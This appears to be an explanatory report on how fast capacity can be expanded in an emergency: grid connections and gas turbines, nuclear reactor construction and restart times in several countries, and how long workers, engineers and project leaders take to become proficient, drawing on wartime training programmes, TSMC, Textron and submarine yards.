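A government with emergency powers could throw out the speculative requests and put urgent ones first, perhaps within weeks. It could also approve new power lines faster. The developers of SunZia, a line of about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, applied for approval in 2006 and didn't get permission to build until 2023. Construction took about two and a half years. Giving some projects priority would do little to relieve a general shortage of transformers.

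### Ways around the wait

Connecting existing grids can be faster than building new stations. During the First World War, electricity shortages held back chemical and steel plants in the north-eastern United States. Before the Second World War, the government surveyed the country's generating capacity and required utilities to link their systems, so that regions with spare power could supply those that were short. It also controlled where new stations were built. CSIS's *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base* credits these measures with preventing shortages from stalling war production, even though electricity demand rose by 68 per cent between 1939 and 1945.

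Planners also moved equipment to wherever it could run first. In November 1942 crews at Grand Coulee were installing two 75,000-kilowatt generators built for Shasta Dam in California, to start the following February, according to the photographer's notes in Fuller (1942), *Completed Rotor (Installation of turbines and generators)*. The dam at Shasta was not ready for them. TVA also moved equipment this way at Douglas, and both projects used generators ordered long before.

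Buyers in the 2020s have often used small gas turbines mounted on trailers. A typical one produces about 30 megawatts and can be running within weeks of arrival if the site has a gas supply. When the AI company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024, the local grid could not yet supply all the power it wanted, so the company brought in turbines. By the spring of 2025, environmental lawyers had counted 35 on the site, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. xAI did not have air permits for them and said that temporary machines did not need any. That July, the county granted a permit for 15.

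Small turbines usually burn at least 50% more fuel than a combined-cycle plant to generate the same electricity. An owner without a grid connection also has to keep spare machines to cover repairs and breakdowns. The owner of a data centre that would otherwise stand idle for two years may gladly pay for both, but the owner of an aluminium smelter probably could not, because electricity is one of a smelter's largest costs.

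New customers can get connected sooner if they agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing American grids could serve another 76 gigawatts of demand if the new users gave up 0.25 per cent of their maximum annual consumption. The extra demand would use generating capacity that stands idle for most of the year. Some areas would still lack the local lines to deliver the power.

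The trailer-mounted turbines come from a much smaller stock. Waits for them also grew as more data centre owners ordered them, and some suppliers began converting used aircraft engines to drive generators.

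## Nuclear power stations

A nuclear station uses the heat from splitting uranium atoms to make steam, which drives a turbine as in a coal station. It takes more work to build because it needs a reactor, cooling systems for the reactor, and a containment building that must hold in radioactive material after an accident or an earthquake. Builders also have to document that work in enough detail to satisfy a safety regulator.

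### What the usual figure leaves out

The standard measure of a reactor's construction time runs from the first pouring of concrete for its foundations to the day it first supplies the grid. Choosing the site, getting the licence, digging the foundations and ordering the large components all come earlier. These components include the reactor vessel, the thick steel container for the fuel, which only a few forges in the world can make.

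The owners of the Vogtle station in Georgia applied for site approval in August 2006, signed the contract for two new reactors in April 2008 and began preparing the ground in 2009. The US regulator granted the licence in February 2012. Builders poured the first concrete for unit 3 in March 2013, and the reactor supplied its first power ten years later, more than 16 years after the site application.

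Some figures also include the time from grid connection to commercial operation, when the owner has finished testing the plant. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in Japan took 39 months from first concrete to grid connection and 48 months from first concrete to commercial operation.

### Averages by decade and country

Sustainability by Numbers' *How long does it take to build a nuclear reactor?* uses the International Atomic Energy Agency's database of the world's power reactors to time those finished by March 2023, from first concrete to commercial operation. The median was 6.3 years. The mean was higher, at 7.5 years, because work on a few reactors stopped for years. One reactor in five took less than five years, and about one in six took a decade or more. The slowest, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, took 43 years, including a long pause when its owner no longer needed the power.

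For reactors begun in 1990 or later, the median falls to 5.7 years and the mean to 6.5. Both could fall even if some countries built more slowly, because construction moved to Asia, where Japan has averaged less than five years and South Korea and China less than six. The sample also leaves out reactors still unfinished in 2023, including Flamanville 3 in France, which EDF, the state electricity company, began in 2007.

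Grouping reactors by the year they joined the grid suggests almost the opposite. The table uses data from the IAEA's *Average Construction Time Span* to show the average number of months between first concrete and grid connection.

| Country | 1965–70 | 1971–76 | 1977–82 | 1983–88 | 1989–94 | 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 44 | 45 | 58 | 47 | 51 | 61 |
| South Korea | | | 61 | 63 | 64 | 57 |
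| France | 64 | 69 | 64 | 77 | 95 | 126 |
| Britain | 68 | 100 | 113 | 159 | 103 | 80 |
| United States | 59 | 71 | 110 | 138 | 188 | 279 |
| World | 60 | 66 | 80 | 98 | 99 | 116 |

Some of these averages cover a single reactor, including the last American and British ones. Statista's *Mean construction time for global nuclear reactors completed between 2014 and 2023* gives a world mean of about ten years. Grouping reactors by completion date can skew the average, because it includes old projects that were finished after long delays. Watts Bar 2, which joined the grid in 2016, alone raised the ten-year average by roughly half a year. Figures for single years are even less reliable. Statista gives a median of 121 months for 2023, when only five reactors joined the grid.

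Official schedules are also unreliable. *The World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025* (Schneider, Hazemann and colleagues, 2026) counts four reactors that joined the grid in 2025, although the industry had expected 13 at the start of the year. It also notes that builders have since abandoned six of the 69 reactors under construction in 2013.

### Ten reactors compared

| Reactor | Approximate megawatts | First concrete | First power to the grid | Months |
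|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder Hall 1, England | 50 | August 1953 | August 1956 | 37 |
| Tricastin 1, France | 900 | November 1974 | May 1980 | 67 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan | 1,300 | November 1992 | January 1996 | 39 |
| Flamanville 3, France | 1,600 | December 2007 | December 2024 | 205 |
| Sanmen 1, China | 1,150 | April 2009 | June 2018 | 110 |
| Taishan 1, China | 1,650 | November 2009 | June 2018 | 103 |
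| Vogtle 3, Georgia | 1,100 | March 2013 | March 2023 | 121 |
| Vogtle 4, Georgia | 1,100 | November 2013 | March 2024 | 123 |
| Tianwan 6, China | 1,050 | September 2016 | May 2021 | 56 |
| Zhangzhou 2, China | 1,100 | September 2020 | November 2025 | 62 |

People who think nuclear construction has gone backwards often point to Calder Hall. It is weak evidence about modern reactors. The British government built it mainly to make plutonium for weapons, next to two plutonium reactors it had recently finished. Calder Hall had no containment building, and each of its reactors produced about a twentieth as much electricity as a large one does now. (The wartime American reactors at Hanford, which made plutonium but no electricity, went up faster still.)

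Britain's later reactors took much longer to build. Construction of Dungeness B began in 1965, before engineers had finished the design, which they had scaled up about twentyfold from a prototype. The station first supplied power in 1983.

### France after 1974

France came closest to an emergency programme for large civil reactors. In March 1974, after the price of oil had roughly quadrupled, the government decided to order 13 reactors within two years. France had connected three reactors to the grid in the six years to 1976, and it connected 23 in the next six. Average construction time fell only from 69 months to 64, so France got its extra electricity by building many reactors at once.

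Tricastin 1, one of the first reactors ordered under the plan, began supplying power more than six years after the decision. Even that pace depended on earlier work, since EDF had already adopted an American design from Westinghouse, which French companies were building at two other sites. By 1986 reactors produced about 70 per cent of the country's electricity.

Europe's reactors of the 1970s and 1980s took a median of seven years and two months to build, according to a 2024 IAEA report cited by ENR, which attributes France's somewhat faster times to its standard design. But France's construction times grew longer as it gained experience. EDF moved to 1,300-megawatt reactors and then to a 1,450-megawatt design, for which it had to abandon its first choice of control system partway through. The four 1,450-megawatt reactors took an average of ten and a half years. EDF also had little reason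 to hurry because electricity demand had grown less than it expected, and the construction records can't show how much of the delay came from each cause.

### How Japan built Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6

Japan's average construction times stayed between 44 and 61 months for 35 years. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) poured the first concrete for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, it already had three reactors running at the station and was building two more. Excavation had started 14 months earlier, so even this project took about four and a third years from first digging to grid connection.

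The speed of construction is more surprising because this was the first reactor of its type. Engineers had been developing the design since the late 1970s and had nearly finished the detailed drawings before construction began. The manufacturers, Hitachi and Toshiba, had also built a series of earlier reactors on similar principles. At the site, some crews assembled steelwork and pipes into large sections on the ground while others were still building the walls. A very large crane then lifted the sections in through the open roof.

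Unit 7, next door, took about 42 months to build. The next two reactors of the same design, at other Japanese stations, took about 46 months each. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from keeping the same crews at one site.

### Familiar and unfamiliar designs in China

China has built both its own standard reactors and new foreign designs, which helps separate the effect of the country from the effect of the design. Sanmen 1 in China, the first AP1000, took 110 months, only 11 fewer than Vogtle 3, which has the same Westinghouse design. Taishan 1, also in China, and Flamanville 3 are both EPRs, a large European design. Taishan 1 took half as long as Flamanville 3, but still more than eight years.

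Chinese builders needed about five years for reactors whose designs they already knew. Statista's *Construction time for new nuclear reactors connected to the grid worldwide* gives 56 months for Tianwan 6, the fastest built of the reactors connected in 2021. Zhangzhou 2, connected in 2025, took 62 months, according to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), which credits standard designs built in series. Rajasthan 7 in India, also connected in 2025, took 163 months.

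One fairly convincing explanation, according to Sustainability by Numbers, is that countries build reactors quickly when they badly need the electricity. That cannot be the whole explanation, because China's demand was growing rapidly while Sanmen and Taishan were under construction. Experience with the particular design seems to matter more. Abdalla Abou-Jaoude of Idaho National Laboratory told a workshop that China has since cut the construction time for its own versions of the AP1000 from about nine years to less than six (National Academies, *Construction Timelines*, 2025).

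Four more Chinese reactors had joined the grid by August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). Construction began between December 2019 and March 2021, so they took roughly five to six and a half years to build. Schneider and colleagues counted 66 reactors under construction worldwide at the beginning of 2026, 36 of them in China. Like France after 1974, China adds capacity fast by building many reactors at once.

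### Unfinished drawings and rework at Vogtle

At Vogtle, construction began before engineers had finished the detailed design. Chrysler saved time by overlapping design and construction at its wartime tank arsenal, but this works badly for a reactor. Before a crew pours a concrete wall, it has to position the steel reinforcement, the anchors for equipment and the openings for pipes. If an engineer later moves a pipe, the crew has to cut into hardened concrete or wait for a new support. The owner must then show that the altered wall still matches the licence.

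In 2012, before crews poured the first concrete, inspectors found that the reinforcement for unit 3's foundations did not match the approved design, and resolving the difference took months. A factory in Louisiana delivered prefabricated sections late and with defects. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, and the owners took over managing the site. In 2021 crews had to redo electrical work in unit 3, partly because they had not kept safety cables far enough apart.

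Stephen Kuczynski, who headed the company that completed and now runs the reactors, told the same workshop that managers, suppliers and workers had all lacked experience of nuclear construction. He also said that unit 4 went much faster than unit 3. By the standard measure, unit 4 took slightly longer, at 123 months compared with 121, but it was faster near the end. After hot tests, in which operators run the plant at working temperature and pressure without fuel, unit 3 needed nearly 15 months of further work before it could load fuel, and unit 4 needed less than four.

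Two more AP1000s, at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, ran into many of the same problems. Their owners abandoned construction in July 2017 after spending about $9 billion.

### Flamanville 3

EDF poured the first concrete at Flamanville in December 2007, more than 16 years after it had last started building a reactor. Many of the engineers and welders who had built its earlier reactors had retired or moved to other work. EDF expected to finish in 2012. Schneider and colleagues put the final cost at €23.7 billion, six times the first estimate after adjusting for inflation.

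In 2019 Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker Peugeot Citroën, investigated the delays for EDF. He blamed an unrealistic schedule, a design that was far from complete, weak management and the loss of skills across French industry.

Rework added several more years. EDF had promised that the main steam pipes would meet such a high standard that engineers need not plan for a break in them. Some welds fell short, including eight inside the containment wall that were very hard to reach. In June 2019 the French regulator told EDF to repair those eight. EDF had to develop remote-controlled equipment for the job, and it postponed loading fuel from late 2019 to late 2022. It loaded the fuel in 2024.

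The reactor was also slow to reach full power, which it did in December 2025, a year after it joined the grid. It first needed the regulator's permission to go above 80 per cent.

### Which causes have been measured

Construction dates are well recorded, but the reasons for delays mostly are not. The effect of regulation is the hardest to assess. American reactors connected to the grid between 1983 and 1988 took 138 months to build on average, more than twice as long as those of the late 1960s. The regulator had tightened its rules while dozens of them were under construction, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and owners had to alter finished work. However, reactors connected in 1971–76 had already taken a fifth longer than those before them. Some utilities also slowed construction on purpose, as they did with coal stations. The averages don't show how many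 months each cause added.

The evidence that repeating a design speeds construction is stronger, since Chinese builders worked much faster on familiar reactors than on new ones in the same period. But the new designs were also imported, so foreign suppliers may account for some of the difference. Jessica Lovering and Jameson McBride, cited by Sustainability by Numbers, found that costs fell as France and South Korea built standard designs but rose in most other places. They measured cost rather than construction time, though the two usually move together.

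Sustainability by Numbers found no clear link between a reactor's size and its construction time. However, many of the largest reactors are in Asia, where construction is fast, and this could hide an effect of size. Within France, the larger types took longer to build.

The benefit of a continuous workforce is mostly inferred. It is consistent with Japan's fast construction and with the troubles at Flamanville and Vogtle, but those two projects also had unfinished designs.

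### Can anyone build a large reactor in under four years?

Japan has several times taken less than four years to get a reactor from first concrete to grid connection, though usually only slightly less. The 13 reactors it connected between 1983 and 1988 took 47 months on average. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 took 39 months, among the shortest times for any large reactor. China's fastest large reactors have taken a little over four years. No programme has repeatedly built large reactors in three years or less. The much shorter times are for small, early reactors such as Vallecitos in California, which took 21 months in the 1950s.

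The large reactors that were built fastest had a finished design, a site already in use and crews who had just built something similar. TVA had most of the same advantages at Douglas Dam. A country without these advantages would first have to spend years training people and qualifying suppliers.

Even with these advantages, much of the work has to happen in order. The containment walls go up in stages, heavy equipment has to be installed before crews can connect it, and the hot tests require a nearly complete plant. But nobody has built a large civil reactor with wartime money and priority, so 39 months may not be the shortest time this sequence allows.

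### Restarting closed reactors

A utility can get nuclear power sooner by reopening a closed reactor that is still intact. The utility must inspect the vessel and steam generators, replace worn parts, order fuel, and hire and license operators again. The regulator then has to approve the restart.

The company Holtec bought the Palisades reactor in Michigan to dismantle it after it closed in 2022, but then decided to reopen it. Inspectors found more damage than expected in the tubes of the steam generators, and workers had to reinforce them. The US regulator allowed the plant to return to operational status in August 2025, about two years after Holtec began applying. The plant was still not producing power at the end of that year.

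| American reactor | Closed | Restart plan announced | Target at announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 2022 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Three Mile Island 1, Pennsylvania | 2019 | September 2024 | 2028 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 2020 | October 2025 | early 2029 |

The owner of Three Mile Island 1, which was not the reactor damaged in 1979, later brought its target restart date forward to 2027. These plans allow roughly three to four years for a restart. An earlier American restart, at Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama, took five years from the decision in 2002 to first power in 2007. The three reactors in the table together have a capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts, the same as two large new reactors. Most other closed American reactors are too far dismantled to reopen.

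Japan has many more idle reactors, because it shut its whole fleet after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then required reactors to meet stricter safety rules. By mid-2025, 14 were back in service and 19 remained idle, according to Schneider and colleagues. The Deep Dive's *Global Nuclear Power Generation Hits All-Time High in 2025* (2026), using International Energy Agency figures, reports that Japan's restarts helped push the world's nuclear output to a record in 2025.

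Sendai 1 was the first reactor to restart under the new rules, in August 2015, 25 months after its owner applied. Others took far longer. The regulator refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart because its owner could not show that there was no active fault beneath the site.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 stopped for an inspection in March 2012. The regulator approved its safety upgrades in 2017 but later barred TEPCO from running the station because of lax security. It lifted the ban at the end of 2023, and the local government agreed to a restart two years later. TEPCO restarted the reactor in early 2026, after it had been idle for more than four times as long as it took to build.

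## Training workers, engineers and senior technical staff

A utility that reopens a closed reactor already has the building and most of the machines, but it cannot run them without licensed operators. Any new plant also needs trained workers. The time from the start of training until a person can do the job to standard without supervision, called the time to proficiency, ranges from about two months to about twenty years. In the longer cases, people spend much of that time at work rather than in a classroom.

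| Job | School or classroom | On the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of one kind of foundry mould core, 1941 | none | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Operator of one machine in an aircraft engine plant, 1941 | 4 weeks | 6 to 8 weeks | 10 to 12 weeks |
| Lens grinder, 14 easier operations, 1940 | none | under 4 months | under 4 months |
| Army aircraft mechanic, routine maintenance, 1943 | 16 weeks | further practice in a unit | over 4 months |
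| All-round machinist, by apprenticeship | classes alongside the work | 3 to 4 years | 3 to 4 years |
| American reactor operator | about 18 months, including simulator and supervised shifts | about 3 years in a power plant beforehand | 4 to 5 years |
| Lens grinder, all 20 operations | none | 5 years or more | 5 years or more |
| Engineer at TSMC's Arizona chip factory | 4 years or more | 12 to 18 months in Taiwan | 5 years or more |
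| Aircraft factory worker, Textron | short course | 5 to 7 years | 5 to 7 years |
| Licensed professional engineer, United States | 4 years | 4 years | 8 years |
| Leader of a large construction project | 4 years | 10 to 20 years | 14 to 24 years |

The totals cover training to different levels, from a machine operator who could do one task to a licensed engineer who can take legal responsibility for a design. The last row is an estimate based on the reactor construction times in the previous section.

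### Production workers

In 1940 the aircraft engine maker Wright contracted to build 1,000 engines a month and chose to make them at a new plant in Lockland, Ohio. It planned to employ 10,000 people there by January 1942. Wright could not find enough skilled machinists, so it split their work into single operations and taught those to beginners, according to the Office of Production Management's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant*. A beginner spent a week on blueprints, measuring instruments and workshop arithmetic, three weeks on one type of machine, and then six to eight weeks on the production line next to an experienced operator.

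Each operator needed about three months of training, and the two schools supplying the plant together trained only 100 people a week. At that rate, they would take a year to provide the 5,200 recruits Wright wanted. A shorter course would not have helped much without more instructors and training machines.

Other wartime employers relied on narrow courses. The Army's basic course for aircraft mechanics took 38 weeks before 1939 and 16 weeks by July 1943, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Shipyards took a few weeks to teach beginners to weld flat seams, and built ships in sections that crews could turn over so that more seams were flat. The Y-12 uranium plant at Oak Ridge trained people without technical backgrounds to run its controls.

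### The lens grinders of 1940

The most famous case of fast training began in the summer of 1940, when American arsenals and navy yards needed 350 more lens grinders. This was the first assignment for Training Within Industry (TWI), a new government service that advised war plants on training their staff. Employers assumed that a lens grinder had to master the whole craft, which took five years or more. *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers*, a modern retelling of the director's account, explains that TWI divided the craft into 20 operations and found that only a few required great precision. It proposed teaching newcomers the 14 easier ones and leaving the rest to existing craftsmen. An experienced worker analysed each task to find the few points that decided whether the lens came out right.

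According to AllAboutLean's summary of TWI's final report, lens training fell from sixty months to less than four. Other accounts give four to six months by the end of 1940 and under six weeks by 1945. Dividing 60 by 4 gives a 15-fold reduction, but this compares training for two different jobs, since the older program taught people to make a whole lens and the newer one taught only part of the work.

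Suppose the hard operations take up 30 per cent of the labour in each lens, and beginners do the rest. A craftsman can then do the hard part of 3.3 lenses in the time one whole lens used to take, so the workshop can more than triple its output without training another craftsman. Beyond that point, extra beginners don't raise output. The workshop has to wait five years for new craftsmen or find an easier way to do the hard operations.

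TWI hoped that other plants would divide up their own skilled jobs, and in November 1940 it published the Office of Production Management's *How to Train Production Operators*, a short guide for workers who had to teach a newcomer. The guide was not enough, so TWI developed a ten-hour course that taught supervisors how to instruct. About a million people had taken the course by September 1945, according to Huntzinger's *The Roots of Lean*.

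TWI also surveyed the plants it served. In May 1943, 48 per cent reported that their training time had fallen by at least a quarter, and by September 1945 all of them did. This is weak evidence of the course's effect, because the plants had volunteered for it and reported their own results, and TWI did not compare them with plants that did not take part.

### What the short courses left out

TWI's managers knew they were not producing craftsmen. The War Manpower Commission's *The Training Within Industry Program* (1943) estimated that an apprentice gained a craftsman's experience in three to four years. A worker who started on a single operation and moved on whenever a vacancy came up might need two or three times as long, and many would never gain that experience.

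An apprentice learns to set up many kinds of machine, choose the order of the cuts and work out why a part has come out wrong. Wright still needed people with these skills, so it brought craftsmen from its main plant in Paterson, New Jersey, to Lockland to make the tools and fixtures. It also brought about 350 supervisors and other key staff. The three-month operators could be productive because others had set up their work.

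The Commission also noted that industry had trained too few apprentices over the previous ten years. Employers had little reason to take on apprentices during the Depression. The craftsmen missing in 1940 would have had to start their apprenticeships by 1936 or 1937.

On an earnings call in July 2026, Lisa Atherton, chief executive of Textron (2026), which makes Cessna and Beechcraft aircraft, said employees need "about 5 to 7 years" to get enough practice on the factory floor, which is longer than an apprenticeship. She called this well proven but gave no data, and she had an interest in a long estimate because an analyst had just asked when the company's investments would start to raise deliveries.

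The staffing figures make her explanation plausible. About half of Textron's aircraft workers had less than five years' experience, compared with under 30 per cent in 2019. Jet deliveries fell from 49 in the second quarter of 2025 to 40 a year later. But commercial turboprop deliveries rose from 34 to 44 in the same period, and AVweb's *Textron Says Newer Workforce Weighing on Jet Deliveries* reports that late engines, wing spars and hydraulic parts were also causing problems.

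The problems caused by late parts and new staff compound each other. If a part is missing, Textron sometimes moves the aircraft down the line and sends workers back to fit it later. According to JustHelicopters' *Record aircraft orders keep climbing. Deliveries can't keep up* (2026), workers may then have to remove installed equipment and reach areas that have since been closed off, and inspectors have to check jobs done in an unusual order. A newcomer who can do the standard job well may never have done it this way. A worker probably needs five to seven years to learn to cope with such disruption, but is useful long before that.

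### Engineers in the Second World War

An American engineering degree normally takes four years. Most states then require four more years of work, usually under a licensed engineer, before they license a graduate as a professional engineer. Many engineers in manufacturing never need the licence, but the rule gives a rough idea of how long a graduate needs supervision.

During the war, American colleges shortened the degree mainly by teaching through the summer. Eight semesters take four years at two semesters a year, but two years and eight months at three. The compression ratio is 1.5, with no reduction in the amount of teaching.

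Industry could not wait even that long, so from 1940 the government paid colleges to run short courses. The programme began with engineering and later added science and management, and from 1942 it was called Engineering, Science, and Management War Training (ESMWT). In the year to June 1942 it enrolled about 450,000 people at 196 institutions for about $20 million, or $44 per person. By 1945 total enrolment had reached about 1.8 million.

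These students did not become engineers, although their numbers were enormous compared with the engineering degrees American colleges were then awarding, well under 20,000 a year. *A Clarkson Mosaic*, a history of a college in northern New York, explains that the college's courses for these students were open to anyone with a high-school education and covered only the subjects that industry needed.

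Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *ESMDT Courses* (1941) describes a typical programme, in which 416 workers from defence plants were enrolled across eight evening courses that ran from autumn until February. The subjects included cost accounting and the strength of materials. Dartmouth professors commuted to Springfield, Vermont, a centre of the machine tool industry, to teach six of the courses. The students kept their jobs, so industry lost none of their working hours. Someone who already knew how to make a part could learn to calculate how much load it would bear, and take over some of an engineer's routine work.

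In 1943 the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, Wright's parent company, sent about 700 women with some college education to seven universities for a ten-month course in aeronautical engineering. Most of them then worked on drawings, tests and calculations under experienced engineers. Like the lens grinders, they learned the parts of a profession that can be taught quickly, which gave the experienced engineers more time for the rest.

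### Soviet engineers, 1928 to 1941

The Soviet Union tried to train many more fully qualified engineers. The number with degrees rose from about 47,000 in 1928 to about 290,000 at the start of 1941, an average of about 16 per cent a year.

Most of these engineers graduated too late for the first five-year plan (1928–1932). A student who entered a five-year course in the autumn of 1928 would have graduated in 1933. The government therefore cut many courses to three or four years and split the large technical institutes into smaller ones, each tied to one branch of industry. It dropped entrance examinations and reserved most places for workers. The number of students in higher education roughly tripled in five years.

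The shorter courses trained students in hundreds of narrow specialities, and factory managers complained that the graduates could not handle anything outside them. In September 1932 the government reversed much of the reform, even though it was desperate for engineers. It brought back entrance examinations, ordered more teaching of theory, and let engineering courses return to about five years.

In the meantime, factories promoted skilled workers without degrees to engineering posts and hired several thousand foreign specialists. The political police made the shortage worse by arresting thousands of the older engineers between 1928 and 1931. That left fewer people to teach the young engineers and the workers at places like the Stalingrad tractor plant, where most workers were novices.

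By 1941, about a decade after the first large student intakes, the expansion of engineering education had given the Soviet Union many engineers who could design weapons and move whole factories east. The totals count diplomas, so they do not show how many graduates could work without supervision.

### Learning to run a process

A degree teaches principles, but workers must also learn the equipment, procedures and faults of their particular plant. Reactor operators are a clear example because a regulator decides when they are ready. In the United States, candidates usually have about three years of power plant experience, then train for about 18 months in classes, on a full-scale simulator and on supervised shifts. The regulator sets a written examination and tests how they respond to simulated faults. Senior operators, who direct the others, normally need more experience.

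Owners can fit this training into the years when a reactor is under construction, so it need not delay the start. They can have the simulator ready long before the reactor. Supervised shifts are harder to arrange for a new design, because there is no operating plant of that design where trainees can practise.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, used its existing plants in Taiwan to train engineers hired for its first Arizona factory. From 2021 it sent about 600 of these engineers to Taiwan, most of them for 12 to 18 months. It also sent experienced staff to Arizona, where about half of the roughly 2,200 employees in 2024 had come from Taiwan. The factory began volume production late that year. A TSMC executive said that the factory's yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan.

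The engineers did most of their training during construction, so it added little to the lead time. In 2023 TSMC blamed a delay of about a year on a shortage of people who knew how to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan. The company had prepared its permanent staff well but had too few skilled workers for the installation, which would last only a year or two.

A manufacturer that stops using a process can lose the ability to repeat it. In 2000 the United States decided to refurbish a nuclear warhead that contained a material code-named Fogbank, which its weapons plants had last made in 1989. Few records of the process survived, and most of the people who had run it had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old instructions, but the material came out wrong. They eventually found that modern cleaning methods were removing an impurity that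 the material needed. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have warned the engineers. The problems delayed the refurbishment by about a year.

### Submarine yards

American submarine yards cannot get experienced people quickly, even with plenty of money. The Navy has ordered about two Virginia-class attack submarines a year since 2011. Since 2022 the two yards that build them, Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News in Virginia, have built only about 1.2 a year, although Congress has given them and their suppliers billions of dollars.

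The shortage goes back to the 1990s, when the Navy bought very few submarines and Electric Boat shed more than half of its workforce. The people it did not hire then would now be its senior welders, planners and foremen. By most estimates, a new shipyard worker needs five years or more to become fully proficient, which is close to Textron's figure for aircraft. Work inside a submarine is cramped, and welds in the pressure hull must pass strict inspection.

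The Navy pays for a 16-week course in Danville, Virginia, that teaches welding, machining and inspection. Graduates still have to learn the job at the yard, but they need less early instruction. Keeping new workers is harder, and in 2025 Navy officials reported that 50 to 60 per cent were leaving the shipyards within a year. If half leave in the first year and 10 per cent of the rest leave in each of the next four, a yard has to hire about three people for each one who stays five years.

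Submarine designers are even harder to replace. In 2007 the research organization RAND found that keeping a core of designers employed between projects would cost the Navy less than letting them go and rebuilding the group later. Some of their work in the meantime would have little immediate value, but the next submarine would not be delayed while people learned how to design one.

### Why experience takes so long to build up

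The people who can teach a scarce skill are the ones industry needs most. Wright chose its 30 instructors from its best machinists, and at times it had to stop promotions because they were stripping some departments of staff. American flying schools also struggled to find and keep qualified instructors, which *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes as a threat to pilot training.

Training more engineers takes experienced ones out of industry years before it supplies new ones. If a country wants 2,000 more graduates a year from a five-year course, with one teacher for every ten students, it has to move 200 engineers from industry into teaching in the first year. By the fifth year, it has 10,000 students and needs 1,000 teachers.

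| Year | Engineers moved to teaching | New graduates in industry | Net change in industry's engineers | Running total, in engineer-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | −200 | −200 |
| 2 | 400 | 0 | −400 | −600 |
| 3 | 600 | 0 | −600 | −1,200 |
| 4 | 800 | 0 | −800 | −2,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | −3,000 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 2,000 | +1,000 | −2,000 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 4,000 | +3,000 | +1,000 |

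Industry makes up its losses only in the seventh year, even if each graduate is as useful as the engineer who left to teach. In an emergency that might end in four years, this programme would reduce output. Evening courses like Dartmouth's avoid most of the loss, because the teachers were already at the college and the students kept working.

The rarity of some faults also limits how quickly people can learn to deal with them. Suppose a fault occurs on average once every five years on each machine. A person looking after one machine has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing it within a year, and would need eleven and a half years for that chance to reach 90 per cent. For someone looking after ten such machines, it reaches 90 per cent after 14 months. Large plants with many identical machines therefore train people faster, which is one reason TSMC's engineers could learn so much in Taiwan in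 a year and a half.

Simulators partly solve this problem because an instructor can produce a rare fault on demand. American regulators made much more use of them after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when operators misread an unfamiliar combination of signals and shut off cooling water that the reactor needed. But a simulator can only reproduce faults that somebody has thought of, so it would not have taught the Fogbank engineers about the missing impurity.

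Project leaders learn slowly because they see the results of their decisions years later. At Vogtle, starting construction before the drawings were complete was still causing rework years afterwards. If a good project leader needs to have worked through two whole projects, gaining that experience takes about ten years when a reactor takes 62 months to build, like Zhangzhou 2 in China, and about twenty when it takes 121 months, like Vogtle 3. A country that builds quickly therefore trains its next project leaders sooner, which may help explain why such countries tend to keep building quickly.

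Governments can put people in charge much earlier than this. Dmitry Ustinov graduated as an engineer in Leningrad in 1934, ran a large arms factory by 1938, and took charge of the Soviet ministry for guns and small arms in June 1941, when he was 32. He was very good at the job, but Stalin's purges had created the vacancies, and the young appointees who succeeded are better known than those who failed. His case shows that twenty years is not a strict minimum, at least for a talented person who inherits working factories and gets responsibility early. It is weaker evidence on whether a country could find a thousand such people at once.

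### Hiring, importing and simplifying

Hiring from a related field can save years. In October 1940 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a laboratory to develop radar that used very short radio waves. Hardly any Americans had worked on this, so the laboratory recruited mostly nuclear physicists, who already knew mathematics, electronics and how to run experiments. They had an experimental set working within about three months. They had a head start because a British mission had just brought the United States a powerful new radio tube and experts who knew how to use it.

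This works best in a new field, where nobody has more than a few years' experience, and helps less in an old one with strict rules. A physicist who joined a submarine yard would still have to learn how to plan the work so that the pipefitters do not block the electricians.

Importing experts is quicker than training them if another country has them and is willing to send them. By the time Britain began building its Astute submarines in the late 1990s, the yard at Barrow had lost most of its workforce and many of its experienced designers. The project ran into serious trouble, and from 2003 the American company Electric Boat sent engineers and managers to help. They improved the planning and the use of computer design tools but could not undo what had already gone wrong, and the first submarine entered service in 2010, about five years late.

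Importing experts also takes them away from work elsewhere. TSMC could spare about a thousand people from a workforce of more than 70,000. But if every country expanded at once, as in a world war or a global boom in chip factories, few experts would be available to import.

Redesigning a product can reduce the skill needed to build it. Textron is using its engineers to make its aircraft easier for new staff to build. Its helicopter division, Bell, has achieved more with this approach. According to Textron, the first wing for Bell's new MV-75 military aircraft took 90 per cent fewer hours of labour than the first wing of the V-22, an earlier aircraft of the same general type, and the next MV-75 wing took 40 per cent fewer hours than the first. The two aircraft have different wings, so the comparison exaggerates what better methods achieved. The improvement also depended on engineers with decades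 of experience of the V-22, so simplifying the work still requires experts, even if fewer are needed on the factory floor.

### Does AI shorten the time to proficiency?

The most direct evidence comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied about 5,200 support agents at a software company that gave them an AI assistant, which suggested replies based partly on what the best agents had written. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The newest and least skilled agents gained about 30 per cent, while the best gained almost nothing. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

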